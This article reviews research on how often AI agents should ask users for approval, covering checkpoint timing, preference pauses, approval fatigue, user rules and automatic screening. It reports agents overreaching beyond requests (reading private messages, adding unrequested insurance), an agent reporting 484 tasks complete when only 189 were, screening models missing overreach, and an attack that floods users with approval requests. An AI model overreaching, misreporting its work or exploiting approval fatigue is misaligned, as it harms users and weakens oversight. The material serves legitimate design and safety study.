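The cart calculation treats each step separately. If an early mistake ruins the later steps, checking only at the end means redoing those steps too. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three existing agents, and seven of them disliked having to wait until the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually confirmed the error, searched the history for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

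The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user last checked the work after step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1))

C is the time needed to check the result, and P₀ is the chance that every step since the last check is right. Pₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m, where m runs from i + 1 to j. Dₘ, Kₘ and Rₘ are the times needed to find that mistake, correct it and redo the work. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the checks that give the lowest total expected time.

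A simplified calculation shows why the best frequency lies between the extremes. It applies the figures above to an eight-step shopping task and assumes that each check takes 9 seconds. It leaves out the time spent finding the mistake and any new mistakes made in the redone steps.

| When the user checks | Expected redoing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 68 seconds | 9 seconds | 77 seconds |
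| After steps 4 and 8 | 44 seconds | 18 seconds | 62 seconds |
| After every second step | 29 seconds | 36 seconds | 65 seconds |
| After every step | 20 seconds | 72 seconds | 92 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because participants had less history to review.

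The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. This favors asking early in a long task, when the agent may still have misunderstood the goal.

The experiment's design favored the model in two ways. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, a far higher rate than a good agent would have on easy tasks. The simulated agent also redid every step after the first mistake, but in a real shopping cart, picking the wrong flour doesn't mean the sugar has to be picked again. The result applies best to work in which each step builds on the last, such as booking a hotel for the dates of a flight.

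The model accounts only for time, and its checks come after the agent has acted. Checking afterward is fine when the agent adds an item to a cart, but too late when it places an order. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for financial loss and other harms, and that checks be mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Pausing for a preference

Some choices depend on preference, so only the user can tell whether the agent chose wrong. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses at these choices, even when they carry no risk. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to be added to a cart and several cost the same, an ordinary agent picks one, while Morae stops and describes the flavors and ratings.

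The idea came from a week-long study in which four blind or low-vision people used a simpler agent for everyday web tasks. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open, such as a travel date or a choice between equally cheap products. Interviews showed that participants had almost never realized there were alternatives.

Morae makes its decision at every step:

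1. It carries out any actions that it needs to see the real choices, such as sorting products by price.
2. It asks itself whether several options fit the request, or whether the user has left out a necessary detail.
3. If so, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to decide, and gathers more if it doesn't.
4. It pauses and builds a small form, with labeled buttons or text fields that work with a screen reader.

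The researchers compared it with other agents on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at the right step.

| Agent | Needed pauses it made | Its pauses that were correct | Success when a pause was needed | Success when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base agent, told to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.6% | 60.0% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
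| OpenAI Operator | 59.1% | 58.7% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.8% |

Simply telling the model to pause hardly worked. Morae found more of the right moments than Operator, but it did worse on tasks where it didn't need to ask anything, and about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

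Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae is based on. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae (4.0, compared with 3.0 and 1.9), and all ten liked it best. Morae was slower, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI, which a calculation based only on time would count against it.

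The Morae study was small, and Peng and colleagues designed the agent for people who can't check the screen for options it passed over. Sighted users may need fewer pauses, though those in Tang and colleagues' study also complained that Operator chose among products without consulting them. Participants in the Morae study disagreed about how often the agent should pause. One was comfortable letting it proceed but thought others might want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

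### What repeated requests do to attention

So far, *q*, the chance that the user notices a mistake, has been a fixed number. If *q* falls with each request, a needless question wastes 9 seconds and also makes the user less likely to notice mistakes in later requests.

Anthropic, which wants users to click less, ran the largest experiment on this question. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If ticket approvals followed the same pattern, users would be about 70% less likely to refuse a harmful request after 50 trivial ones.

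The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't mean users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied software practitioners' habits through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may well overstate their care in a survey. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so someone who clicks through most requests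 may still pay attention to one that clearly shows a serious consequence.

Records of real work suggest the same thing. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Some of the extra trust could be deserved, because the agents may have improved and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

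In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports all concern files on a computer, not web pages. Problems with the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without review, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request hadn't told the user enough. In one, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. A request to click "Continue" on the ticket page likewise doesn't tell the user what the click will do.

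People post reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers can't show how often habitual approval does harm. They do show that too many requests and too little information make each other worse, because a user who learns nothing from one request has little reason to read the next.

### Requests, rules and screening compared

Yan's experiment compared three ways of dividing decisions between the user and the software. It received 121 complete submissions from people outside the software industry, and the analysis includes 113. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged an airport trip and finalized the plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

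One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a screening model flagged. Each member of the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time per person |
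|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Screening by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked about everything (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time compared with asking about everything. Most needed actions went through in all three groups, although "never" rules blocked 11 of them.

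The rules were weak because participants mostly used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when asked. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Participants also approved, when asked, 24 of 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

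One of the seven overreaches was a $12 travel insurance policy that the user hadn't requested. The people who saw that request approved it 35% of the time in the first group, 50% in the second and 61% in the third. The request described the action plainly, so some participants may have approved it because they wanted the insurance, especially as no real money was involved.

The screening model referred all seven overreaches and only three needed actions, which is close to the best selection one could hope for. People still approved 46% of the overreaches, and they blocked no more than those who had to answer all 18 requests. Cutting out the needless questions didn't by itself make people more careful with the others, though 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to set in.

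### Four ways to ask less

The calculation implies that an agent should make fewer, better-placed requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, each request made the next approval more likely, and fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The strength of this fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed the ranking of policies. An agent that asks less often may skip the one request that would have stopped a bad purchase. A fixed list of committing actions that always need a request limits this risk, because the agent can't decide against asking.

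The software also needs to limit how many approval requests an agent can make, because an attacker who controls a page could provoke one request after another until the user gives in. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests with a simulated approver, this attack always worked when there was no limit. In most designs with a limit, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

**Grouped requests** replace several small questions with one larger one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan, though they may reject one because of taste rather than danger. However, a single "yes" can approve a bad item along with the good ones. Grouping works better for finished, reversible work. For example, a user can easily review four items in a cart together just before placing the order.

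Zhong and colleagues apply this idea to files with YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews and commits them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary setup and matched its 99% success rate. It makes mistakes so easy to undo that most questions aren't worth asking. Shopping carts and email drafts offer a similar chance to review on the web, but the agent still needs to ask before placing an order or sending a company a passport number, because a separate holding area can't reverse either one.

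**Advance rules** take up the user's time only once. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing to them, and Zhong and colleagues argue that fixed rules don't suit agents because nobody can predict what a task will require. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent permission systems, warns that "always allow" settings can widen what the agent can do without the user noticing. Yan proposes narrower rules, limited by recipient, amount or purpose. "Buy train tickets from this company for up to €60, without extras" leaves less undecided than "ask before spending money", and software can check it.

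Yan also suggests that the system propose such rules after repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so an agent that learned from it could turn a bad habit into a permanent permission. A system could reduce that risk by asking about the new rule separately, when the user isn't busy, and never creating it from approvals alone.

**Automatic screening** lets a model review each action and involve the user only when something looks wrong. According to the *Reframing* survey from May 2026, screening by risk is the only approach that promises both little fatigue and strong security, but no product had adopted it at the time. Anthropic has since made something close to it the default in Claude Code for most individual and team customers. In the test with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's screening model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands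 that people mostly approved.

Screening models can miss actions that the user should confirm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its screening model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded the user's request, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorize overwriting a project's history. Anthropic accepts that this screening is arguably worse than careful manual review, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

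It is also unclear how well these results transfer to websites. The screening model reads the user's messages and the agent's bare commands, which often show what they will do. To tell what a click will do, a screening model for a browser agent would have to read the page, which could mislead it. Screening is therefore better suited to the many small clicks than to the final one.

If the user had asked for "a morning train" instead of the 9:10, an agent that combined these remedies sensibly would ask two questions. It would ask the first at the search results, because only the user can say whether leaving at 9:40 is worth saving €16. It would ask the second before clicking "Continue", however confident it was. A rule against extras would let it untick the insurance without asking, and a screening model could check the clicks in between.
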